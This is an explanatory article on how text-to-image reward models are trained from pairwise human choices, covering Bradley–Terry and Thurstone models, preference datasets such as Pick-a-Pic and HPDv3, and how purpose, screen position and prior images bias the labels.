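# Learning Preferences from Pairwise Image Comparisons: How Context Distorts the Reward

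## What does a choice between two images tell a reward model?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers want it to produce pictures that people like, but nobody has a formula for that. So they collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. They use many such choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which takes an image (usually with its prompt) and returns one number meant to predict preference. The choices also depend on things outside both pictures, such as the judge's purpose, the wording of the question and whatever else is on the screen. If those things consistently shift choices in one direction, they also shift the reward model's scores.

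*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected users' choices through a web app. A user who types "a hedgehog", for example, sees two images and clicks the better one. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Each example in the dataset consists of the prompt, the two images and a label for the winner or a tie. The dataset doesn't record why the user chose an image or what they wanted it for.

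### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is to score several images generated for one prompt and keep the best. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, picked the top image out of 64 this way. Kirstain and colleagues selected images with PickScore, the reward model they trained on their own data, and people preferred those images to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

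Selection discards most of the images the generator makes, so developers also train the generator on the score. The usual objective, given in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to maximise the average reward of the generated images minus a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. One method, from Xu and colleagues, is for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They used 40 steps, and their reward model could not distinguish good images from bad ones in the first 15 but generally could after 30. Their method therefore stops at a random late step, scores the finished image that the generator predicts from there, and adjusts the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score.

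Reward models can also rank generators and filter training data, keeping only high-scoring images for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by eye on 100 real user prompts, and the average ImageReward score gave the same order. When they instead scored smaller images made from ordinary photo captions with the same reward model, DALL-E 2 moved from third place to first. A fixed reward model's ranking of generators can therefore depend on the prompts.

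Pairwise choices are now used both to train image generators and to evaluate them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training two leading generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, on a preference reward combined with rewards for following the prompt. It then reports an Elo score from the Arena leaderboard, where visitors vote between the outputs of competing models. Elo, the chess rating system, uses the same mathematics as the reward model.

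### From a wavering judge to a formula

The reasoning that turns clicks into scores is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from a familiar nuisance: the same person, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. The specimens might be weights, handwriting samples or children's drawings. Thurstone's explanation was that a specimen has no fixed value in the judge's mind. Each look produces a momentary value that fluctuates around a typical one, and the judge picks whichever specimen comes out higher at that moment. Specimens far apart in typical value rarely swap places, while close ones often do, so the rate of swapping measures the distance between them. In symbols:

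S₁ − S₂ = z · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the fluctuations, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. A table of the normal curve converts the share of judgements that favour the first specimen into z. In the simplest version (Thurstone's Case V), the fluctuations are equally large and uncorrelated, and the distance S₁ − S₂ is 1.414 · z, in units of the size of one fluctuation. If 73% of judgements favour the first hedgehog, z is 0.61 and the hedgehogs are 0.87 units apart.

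The Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice for reward models, keeps this picture and changes the shape of the noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Give each image a positive strength π, and let A beat B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). With r as the logarithm of π, this becomes

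P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Thurstone's model and this formula can both be derived by supposing that a momentary impression summarizes many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise follows the normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, the noise typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives exactly the logistic formula. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so for most purposes the choice between them matters little.

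The formula also makes a stronger assumption, which is that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody ever compared A with C. A modest number of comparisons can therefore place many images on one scale. It also means the model cannot represent a cycle in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

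### One click, in numbers

To train a reward model, developers start with some setting of its weights and penalise it for every choice to which it gave a low probability. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and training lowers the average of this over the dataset. Say the current scores for the two hedgehogs are r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. If the user clicks A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the user clicks B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

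Each click changes the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice. If the model predicted a 73% chance of A, a click on A pushes r(A) up and r(B) down with a gradient of size 0.27 each, while a click on B pushes them the opposite way with a gradient of size 0.73. If the scores were free numbers and the step size were 0.5, a click on A would increase the difference from 1 to 1.27 and raise the predicted chance of A to 78%. In a real reward model, a neural network with shared weights produces the scores, so the step also moves the scores of other images that resemble A or B. Training on clicks relies on this, because the model has to score images nobody has judged, but a quirk in the clicks can spread to those images too.

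A tie pulls the two scores together. For ties, Kirstain and colleagues set the training target to one half for each image, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

If 73 of 100 people pick A, the loss on this pair is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(73/27), or about 0.99. This difference reflects how often people choose A, not how strongly they prefer it. A slight advantage that everyone notices therefore produces a larger gap than strong preferences that divide people evenly. The scores also have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every image's score leaves all predicted choices the same. The data support score differences only between images that people compared, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

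A click also doesn't record why someone preferred an image. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in a typical pair differ in style, visible flaws and faithfulness to the prompt, so a reward model can predict many choices from looks alone. They tested HPSv3, a reward model trained on more than a million pairs, on Winoground, which checks whether a model can tell apart captions that arrange the same things differently. HPSv3 got 66.9% right, compared with 83.4% for the general vision-language model it was built from, so learning to predict human choices had made it worse at reading pictures.

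### What the formula takes for granted

The function r takes only the image and the prompt as inputs, so the formula assumes that the score is the same for every judge, screen, purpose and date. Individual judgements may vary around that score, but only with noise of the assumed shape. Thurstone was more careful here than most later users of the idea. In his account, the law applied first of all to a single observer making many judgements, and extending it to a group was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

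The formula also treats judgements as independent of one another once the scores are given, so seeing an excellent image in one comparison should not change the next choice. Common ways of collecting data make this assumption doubtful even before we consider psychological effects. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the winning image stays on screen and is compared with a new one, so successive choices share an image. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, all from one person's ordering.

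Finally, other options must have no influence. Within a pair, this means that seeing B does not change the value the judge finds in A, which corresponds to setting ρ to zero in Thurstone's law. Thurstone described two ways this could fail. A judge in a generous mood may rate both specimens higher than usual, or a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse and so exaggerate the difference between them. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and drawings, but the conjecture still needed to be tested. Luce's choice axiom, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, applies the same idea to larger sets. Adding a third hedgehog to the screen may take votes from both A and B, but it must not change the odds between them.

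Real choices break all of these assumptions to some degree. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert notes that preferences drift over time, depend on context and framing, and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. How much damage this does depends on the kind of violation.

### Why people compare instead of rating

A score from 1 to 10 would seem to give more information per answer than a choice between two items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that the two groups' answers could be compared directly.

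| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. If people compared two things by first scoring each one, the results should have matched, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare this way. The tasks in the last two rows are the closest to judging generated images, but they had no correct answer. "Error" there means disagreement between answers, and the advantage in accuracy shrinks to a few points. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to compare images than the circles suggest, and the case rests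 more on speed and calibration.

Ratings are hard to calibrate because one person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person may grow harsher over an afternoon. A comparison removes this problem, since harshness that lowers both images' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. But each answer provides only a single bit of information. Shah and colleagues show that comparisons give better estimates overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. They advise checking first on a few items with known answers, but matters of taste have no known answers. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise choices anyway and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

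### Context, frame and framing effect

A rater's harshness cancels out because it affects both images equally, but many other influences affect the two images differently. *Context* is everything other than the two images that affects the choice, including the prompt, the purpose, the wording of the question, the position on the screen, and the images that came before. A *frame* is one fixed context in which people compare a set of images. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by a feature of the frame that should not matter, such as which side an image is on.

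The last two terms come from the psychology of decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described to a second group as leaving 400 to die, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to the way the relative heights of two mountains seem to reverse as the viewer moves. They used "frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on habits and character. A frame in image comparison is narrower. It covers what the person running the study can hold fixed, and judges inside one frame can still have different things in mind.

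Not every effect of context is a framing effect. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate generated images from 1 to 4 for different uses. One picture for the prompt "a hedgehog" averaged 2 as a phone background and 3.33 as a T-shirt graphic. Only three people rated it for each use, and not the same three, so this is just an illustration. The difference need not be a mistake, since a bold figure that looks good on a shirt may be irritating behind a screen full of icons. If the picture had scored differently on the left of the screen than on the right, that would be a framing effect, because its position doesn't change how well it suits either use.

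The reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. People choosing a shirt might prefer this hedgehog to one that would suit either use moderately well, while people choosing a wallpaper might prefer the other image. The dataset records both groups' choices under the same words, "a hedgehog", without the purpose. The purpose is hidden context because it affected the label but is not an input to the reward model. One group's choices push the difference between the two images' rewards up and the other's push it down, so the final difference depends on how many people from each group made the comparison.

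## How are pairwise image choices collected?

Whether the shirt group and the wallpaper group get the same label depends on who judges the images and on the on-screen instructions. Some teams let people generate images for their own use and log their choices. These users have a real purpose, but the teams don't record it. Other teams hire people to judge images made from strangers' prompts. These judges can all follow the same written rules, but they have to guess what the stranger wanted.

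### Users judging their own requests

For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users sign in with a Gmail or Discord account, and a new image replaces each rejected one until the user changes the prompt. The team had tested three layouts: four images without a tie option, two images without a tie option, and two images with one. The last layout kept users most engaged and gave the highest agreement between raters.

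Because the winner stays on screen, the same image and the same purpose can count several times. Suppose a user who wants a T-shirt graphic types "a hedgehog", picks image A over B, then A over C, then D over A. The dataset gains three examples, all of which include A and reflect the user's need for a T-shirt graphic. If A happens to suit shirts unusually well, that has helped it win twice, and the reward model is trained on those wins as two separate pieces of evidence. B disappears after one loss, even if the choice was close.

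Familiarity can also affect the choices. In every comparison after the first, the user has already seen the previous winner but not the other image. If people get bored with images they have been looking at, or attached to them, this always affects how they judge the previous winner. When a user chooses D over A, we can't tell whether D was better or the user was tired of A.

By the time of their paper, Kirstain and colleagues had gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users. They ran their experiments on an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples, covering 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users. That is about 133 choices per user and 16 per prompt, but the choices are spread unevenly across prompts. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that prompts occurring more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples.

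Kirstain and colleagues partly correct for this by giving each example less weight in training the more often its prompt occurs. Because the weighting is by prompt and not by user, someone who writes many different prompts still has more influence than a casual user. They also capped each user's interactions, initially at 1,000, and banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

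Arena, the voting site behind the leaderboard, also collects choices from people who wrote the prompt themselves. They vote without knowing which model made which image. Arena's original interface, built for chatbots, let voters choose either side, a tie or "both are bad". The last option is useful because a vote for the better of two bad images is otherwise recorded the same way as a vote for the better of two good ones.

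*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trains a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, eight to nine times the size of the Pick-a-Pic training set. The votes run from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026 and cover more than 100 image generators. Careless voters and low-quality prompts were removed before training. For each remaining vote, the model's input consists of a fixed instruction, the prompt and the two competing images. The input omits the voter's identity and the date, so the reward model can't account for any drift in taste over those fourteen months.

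A reward model can sometimes recover much of a user's purpose from the prompt. One Arena user asked for a "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", which is almost certainly a graphic for a game. But another asked for "cat in red moccasins", which could be for anything. The same team had an AI model sort 10,000 Arena prompts by how much freedom they leave. It classed 3,140 as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open, meaning that the prompt invites embellishment. The team had already removed very short prompts, so unfiltered Arena prompts probably leave even more unsaid. Some prompts are very detailed, though. They average about 430 words in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a test set that draws on the same votes and selects for difficulty.

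### Hired judges and written rules

Xu and colleagues used an algorithm to select 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed by real users and the resulting images. They recruited annotators through a professional annotation company. Candidates studied a guide, then took a test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers and with the majority of other annotators. Those with low agreement were rejected, which excludes careless people but also careful people with unusual taste.

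An annotator works through one prompt at a time:

1. Choose a category for the prompt and flag problems, such as an unclear request.
2. Rate each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity (whether things have the shape they should, so that a unicorn has one horn). Tick boxes for specific faults, such as malformed bodies.
3. Drag all the images, between four and nine of them, into five slots from best to worst.

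Each slot holds at most two images, and two images in the same slot count as a tie. The limit is meant to make annotators distinguish between images, but some ties are unavoidable. Nine images fit into five slots only if four slots hold two each, so four of the 36 pairs must be ties and at most 32 can have a winner.

The software also rejects any ranking that contradicts the scores from step 2, so annotators aren't making a fresh comparison like those Shah and colleagues tested. An annotator's harshness still doesn't affect the ranking, because one person scores all the images for a prompt.

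Under the guide, annotators judge which images they would "prefer to receive from AI painters", with rules for common conflicts. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank the match to the prompt, but if one image clearly matches better and is only slightly worse in other respects, annotators should prefer it. When a prompt is confusing, they should infer what its author intended. They had a Chinese machine translation of each prompt and could search the web for unfamiliar terms, so they sometimes judged images against a translation of a terse prompt written by someone else.

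Over two months, Xu and colleagues collected valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Quality inspectors checked the work, but only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, so one person's reading of a prompt decided about 15 pairs on average.

Wu and colleagues went further and changed the prompts themselves. Their dataset, HPDv2 (Human Preference Dataset v2), also draws on DiffusionDB, where users tend to add many style words. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site. Some combine contradictory styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyper-realism. The team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. For example, a long request for the "queen goddess isis" in the style of two named artists became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian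 goddess Isis."

The images were generated from the rewritten prompts, so the generator and the judge used the same text, which removes one source of confusion. But the rewriting removed style words that were often the best clue to what the user wanted. As a result, the choices were made in a context no user actually had, and neither the images nor the choices reflect those words.

Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and seven to check the rankings. In the training set, one person ranked four images per prompt, which gives six pairs. The paper reports 645,090 training choices, exactly six for each of the 107,515 groups, so there are no ties. In the test set, ten people ranked each of 400 groups of nine or ten images, producing another 153,000 choices. Readers can see whether different people ranked the same images differently only in the test set. The team didn't record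 which annotator made which choice, so nobody can separate one contractor's preferences from everyone else's.

Under the HPDv2 guide, annotators rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". An image that is more attractive and has fewer flaws should rank higher, even if the other follows the prompt better. Annotators should rely on the prompt mainly when two images are about equally appealing. In the guide's example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture with elf ears instead of horns should rank above a badly distorted and blurry one.

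Both guides would probably lead to the same choice in the cat example, but they can lead to different choices in milder cases. Suppose the prompt is "a hedgehog wearing two hats". Image A is beautiful but has only one hat, while image B has both hats but is a little blurry and clearly less attractive. B should win under the ImageReward guide because it matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. A should win under the HPDv2 guide. Two careful annotators with the same taste would therefore give opposite labels if they followed different guides.

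### Many judges for one pair

An annotator may make a mistake or have unusual taste, and a single label isn't enough to detect either. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in HPDv3, its successor to the HPDv2 dataset, by showing each pair to between 9 and 19 people. HPDv3 also adds high-quality real photographs and images from newer generators, and contains 1.17 million comparisons in total.

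To qualify, a candidate judges 20 pairs and has to match the accepted answers, which come from 20 professional artists, on at least 16. A qualified judge then sees a prompt and two images and has to pick one image, so ties aren't possible. Judges are told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and "choose the one you prefer". They are also told not to go only by the match to the prompt, and to ignore differences in image size. On one example pair, the nine judges took 9.56 seconds on average and the quickest took 1.27 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a long prompt.

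Ma and colleagues then keep only the pairs on which judges largely agree, with an agreement threshold of 90%. They train their reward model on new pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. A pair on which eight of nine judges agreed has a confidence score of 0.98, so confidence is evidently not just the share of votes.

Such a filter removes slips, but it also removes real disagreement. In the earlier hedgehog example, 73% of people prefer A. The chance that nine random people all pick A is 0.73⁹, or about 6%, so a rule requiring all nine to agree would almost always remove this pair. If the pair did survive, the dataset would record a unanimous win for A, and the reward model would learn a much larger gap than 73% implies. Pairs on which people disagree because they have different purposes in mind, such as a shirt or wallpaper, are among the most likely to be removed. The filter also does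 not correct for influences that push everyone the same way. If the instruction leads all nine judges to forgive a missing hat, the pair still passes.

HPDv3 combines choices by judges who followed an instruction with choices by Midjourney users who wanted the image. Midjourney's image generator, which has a large community on the chat platform Discord, gives users four images per prompt, and they select a favourite. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 of these images and turned the selections into pairs without sending the images to their own judges.

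### Choosing between different subjects

In all the designs so far, both images in a pair come from the same prompt. Midjourney's ranking page can pair images from different prompts, because the company wants to learn a person's taste in general. According to its launch note, Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, a prompt leaves a lot "unspoken", and the generator normally fills the gaps with the community's combined preferences. A user who has ranked enough pairs can add a short code to any prompt so that the generator uses their own taste instead. At launch this took roughly 200 rankings or likes. Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 and said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200.

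The question raters are asked has stayed much the same. In Midjourney's *V7 Rating Party*, a call for volunteers to rate images before a new version came out, users pick the image they find "more beautiful", by their own taste. They press 1 for the left image, 2 for the right and 3 to skip. A skip can mean either that the images are equally good or that the user can't compare them, so it is not quite a tie. The images come from random community prompts, and for that round Midjourney chose pairs with strongly differing aesthetics.

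The essayist gwern made 5,445 choices on an earlier version of the page in 2024 and described the experience in *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*. A typical pair might be a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. If the user picks the painting, the reason could be that the photo was badly lit, or that the user dislikes photos or swimsuits. If both images showed hedgehogs, most of these explanations would be ruled out. gwern recommends comparing images that are as similar as possible except in style, and skipping pairs whose outcome the system can already predict. A comparison in which both images are equally likely to be chosen provides one bit of information, while one in which an image has a 95% chance of being chosen provides less than 0.29 bits.

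gwern also reported ignoring the prompts shown on the page, because attractive images so often failed to follow them. A reward model that takes the prompt as input would therefore be learning from choices made without regard to it. gwern also had to try not to click on the glossy, unimaginative image, especially after many ratings. If other users tire in the same way, long sessions would favour glossy images. This is one person's account, and gwern still found the personalised images better. Another user replied that most of the roughly 2,000 images they had ranked were nothing they would want to make, yet their profile had picked up some of their key tastes. Choices between unrelated pictures evidently do carry information about taste, though learning those tastes takes many clicks.

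Midjourney has also used the same question for different purposes. *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* used prompts that ask for written text, because the company hoped to improve its typography, but users still had to pick the more beautiful image. Someone following that instruction would choose a beautiful café sign with a misspelt name over a plain one with the right name. Display size also varies between rounds. Midjourney said in *High-res rating* that no earlier ranking round had shown images at full 2K resolution, so fine texture that looks good or bad at that size could hardly have influenced the earlier choices.

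### What each design controls

| Design | Holds fixed | Lets vary | Fails to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Prompt within a pair; two images on screen | User; purpose; which image is already familiar | What the user wanted the image for |
| Arena votes | Prompt within a pair; hidden model names | Voter; purpose; date | What the voter wanted the image for |
| ImageReward | Prompt and annotator within a ranking; written rules | Number of images on screen; the annotator's guess at intent | What the prompt's author wanted |
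| HPDv2 | Rewritten prompt; written rules | Annotator from group to group | Which annotator chose; the style the author asked for |
| HPDv3, hired judges | Prompt; instruction; two images on screen | The 9 to 19 judges; time per choice | What the image is for |
| Midjourney's ranking page | Question; keys | Subject and style within a pair; resolution between rounds | Which difference decided the choice |

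None of these designs includes a question about what the image is for. The hired judges have no use in mind unless they imagine one, and two judges may imagine different uses. One extra question would get this information from users who write their own prompts, though it might make them think harder about the image's purpose than they otherwise would.

### The 2023 datasets in 2026

The images in Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv2 no longer show what image generators can do, but the choices people made between them are still used for training. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries, and Ma and colleagues built HPDv3 partly because HPDv2 included nothing later than Stable Diffusion 2.0. To train HPSv3, they combined 652,000 of their new pairs and 150,000 from Midjourney users with 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2 and 120,000 from ImageReward. Nearly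 half of the 1.52 million training pairs therefore come from the three 2023 datasets.

Reward models from 2023 are also still in use. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the Arena team trained FLUX.2 with PickScore as well as with their own reward model, and they chose PickScore for the version of their recipe that outsiders can reproduce. A rival method in their comparison combines PickScore with HPSv2, the reward model trained on HPDv2. Choices that a few thousand volunteers made in 2023, between images from much weaker generators, therefore still influenced the training of a leading generator in 2026.

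HPSv3 was trained on pooled datasets whose annotators were given different rules. Some annotators should have picked the hedgehog with two hats, and others the prettier one with a single hat. The model's input is the image and the prompt, so it doesn't include which guide an annotator had read.

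## How does the situation of the judge change which image wins?

Besides the guide, a judge's choice can depend on what the image is for, whether the judge wrote the prompt, which side of the screen each image is on, which images the judge saw earlier, and how many other images are on the screen.

How a judge would react to learning about one of these influences shows whether it is a framing effect. Someone who picked an image for a T-shirt would readily agree that they might want a different one for their phone. But if they learned that they had picked the image only because it was on the left, they would probably want to choose again.

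### One image, three purposes

Dutta and colleagues tested purpose directly. They took 1,338 prompts from PartiPrompts, a public collection of test prompts, and generated four images for each. Nine annotators rated how well each image would serve a stated purpose, from 1 (very poorly) to 4 (very well). They worked in three groups of three, and the groups swapped purposes between blocks of prompts:

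| | Prompts 1–446 | Prompts 447–892 | Prompts 893–1,338 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Presentation | Phone background | T-shirt |
| Group 2 | Phone background | T-shirt | Presentation |
| Group 3 | T-shirt | Presentation | Phone background |

Every image could get three ratings for each purpose, always from different people. The instructions told annotators to disregard the image's dimensions, so a wide picture shouldn't have lost marks as a phone background for its shape. But phone owners care about shape, so the study may understate how much purpose matters.

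The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Within a purpose, they compared each person's rating with the average of the other two. Between purposes, they compared the average of all three ratings for one purpose with the average for another.

| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Phone background, between people | 0.347 |
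| Presentation, between people | 0.436 |
| T-shirt, between people | 0.447 |
| T-shirt with phone background | 0.293 |
| Phone background with presentation | 0.302 |
| Presentation with T-shirt | 0.458 |

Even people with the same purpose in mind disagreed a lot, most of all about phone backgrounds. Phone ratings also matched the ratings for the other two purposes poorly. Presentation and T-shirt ratings seem to match each other as well as different people's ratings for a single purpose do, which might suggest that switching between those two uses makes no difference.

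But the last three figures compare averages of three ratings, which are steadier than one person's rating. If purpose made no difference, these figures should be clearly higher than the first three. They should all be roughly 0.6, based on the within-purpose figures and assuming that each rating is a shared judgement plus independent noise. The observed 0.458 is somewhat lower, and the two figures involving phones are only about half the expected value. This is a rough calculation from nine people, but it suggests that purpose mattered for all three pairs.

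The hedgehog averaged 2 as a phone background and 3.33 on a T-shirt, but its individual ratings show how the two kinds of disagreement mix. Its phone ratings were 1, 3 and 2, its presentation ratings 3, 2 and 4, and its T-shirt ratings 4, 3 and 3. One phone judge gave it a 3, the same rating that two of the T-shirt judges gave it.

Dutta and colleagues also found three recurring themes in the annotators' explanations of their ratings: how good the image looks, how well it matches the prompt, and whether the requested objects or text are present and recognisable. For the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it", one annotator judging for T-shirt use gave a 2 for distortion, another gave a 3 because the image fitted the prompt, and a third gave a 1 because the words were missing. The themes help explain why people with the same purpose disagree, but not what made an image better for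 a shirt than for a phone.

The study also doesn't show how often a change of purpose would change the winner of a pair. If all four hedgehog images lost a point when judged as phone backgrounds, every rating would change but the same image would still win. Dutta and colleagues don't report how often the order of the four images reversed. No group rated the images without a stated purpose, so we don't know which use, if any, hired judges imagine when nobody names one.

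Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) later used these ratings to train reward models without telling the models what each image was for. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, they averaged all the ratings of each image into a single score. The hedgehog's score is 2.78, which is too high for a phone and too low for a shirt. They tested whether a reward model would do better if it first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as photorealism and a match with the objects in the prompt, but it did worse than a model trained directly on the averages. They list averaging across uses as one possible reason. This seems plausible, since someone might want a photorealistic owl in a presentation but not on a T-shirt, and an average over both uses hides the value of photorealism in each.

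### Judging someone else's request

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well outsiders could predict the choices of people who had written their own prompts. They set aside 500 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, each with a different prompt from a different user. The outsiders, friends and colleagues whom the researchers call "experts", scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore.

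Users could declare ties, so these percentages are average scores rather than shares of correct picks. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of them is a tie, and nothing if they picked opposite images. Someone who flips a coin and never declares a tie would average 50%. Someone who always declares a tie would get half a point when the user picked a winner and a full point when the user didn't, for an average of 56.8% if 13.6% of the users' labels are ties. The researchers tuned how readily each program declared ties, which probably explains why their random baseline is above 50%.

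The outsiders scored only about a quarter of the way from random to perfect. Kirstain and colleagues explain this by saying that the user starts with an idea for an image, perhaps an incomplete one, and writes a prompt that may leave out details, while the outsiders were "oblivious to the original user's context, idea, and motivation". On this view, even a careful hired judge is deciding which image seems better for the words of the prompt, which is a different question from the user's.

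However, PickScore was given only the same prompt and images as the outsiders, not the user's idea, so missing context can't explain its higher score. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of choices by Pick-a-Pic users, and may have captured their common tastes better than the researchers' friends did. The programs were also tuned for when to declare a tie, while the outsiders decided for themselves. In any case, with 500 examples, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

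The larger gap, between both scores and 100%, may exist because users had an unstated purpose, had unusual taste, or clicked almost at random between two similar images. To separate these causes, the researchers could have told some outsiders what the user wanted, and asked users to judge their own pairs again a week later. Without those comparisons, the test shows that outsiders predict users' choices poorly, but not how much of this is due to missing context.

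### Left or right

Statisticians call a preference for one side of the screen an order effect. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) compares it to home advantage in sport.

Careful judges may have no overall preference for the left or right image. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 60 pairs of AI-generated images each and tracked their eyes. The software put each image on the left or right at random, and people chose with the arrow keys. They picked the left image in 50.1% of the 1,800 choices, so an overall side preference of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. Which image they looked at first didn't predict their choice either.

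Random placement alone couldn't have produced the even split between left and right choices, although Papadopoulos and colleagues call the data "balanced by design". A person who always pressed the left arrow would still have chosen left every time. The split is therefore evidence that these judges had no overall bias toward one side, although some could have leaned left and others right. They were paid volunteers in a laboratory with little reason to rush, and they took 11 seconds per pair on average.

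*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examines 52,043 comparisons in which 342 people judged the quality of distorted photographs over the internet. A statistical test for side preference identified a group of annotators who, for the photograph the researchers examined closely, had answered "left" every time. This happened because the website had preselected the left button, so a lazy annotator could submit answers without choosing anything.

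Position can also affect people who are trying to answer properly, especially when the images are hard to tell apart. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers saw a reference image from the space telescope beside a row of others and selected the ones most like it. They chose images in the slots nearest the reference too often. The same images appeared in every slot on different pages, so differences between the images can't explain this. The bias was strongest in the phase with many sets of very similar images. Pairs have a different layout, but they also often contain nearly identical images when both come from one generator and one prompt.

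AI judges can have a much stronger position bias than the people in the eye-tracking study. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen picked the first image it received in 44.8% to 51.8% of calls, depending on the answer format, whereas an unbiased judge would have picked it in 27.8%.

The usual precaution is to randomise which side each image appears on. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), which compares methods for rewriting prompts, did this separately for every comparison. Randomising stops a habit of clicking left from favouring one method, but the careless clicks remain in the data.

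### What came just before

In most labelling jobs, people judge hundreds of images in a row. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) tested whether each judgement affects the next, using a task modelled on dating apps. Sixteen women each saw 30 men's profile pictures ten times in random order. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the participant then pressed a key for attractive or unattractive. The women called a face attractive more often when the face before it had been attractive (t(15) = 4.13, p < 0.001). The face two places back had the same effect, but weaker. As a check, the researchers looked at the face that came after each judgement, which couldn't have influenced it, and found no effect.

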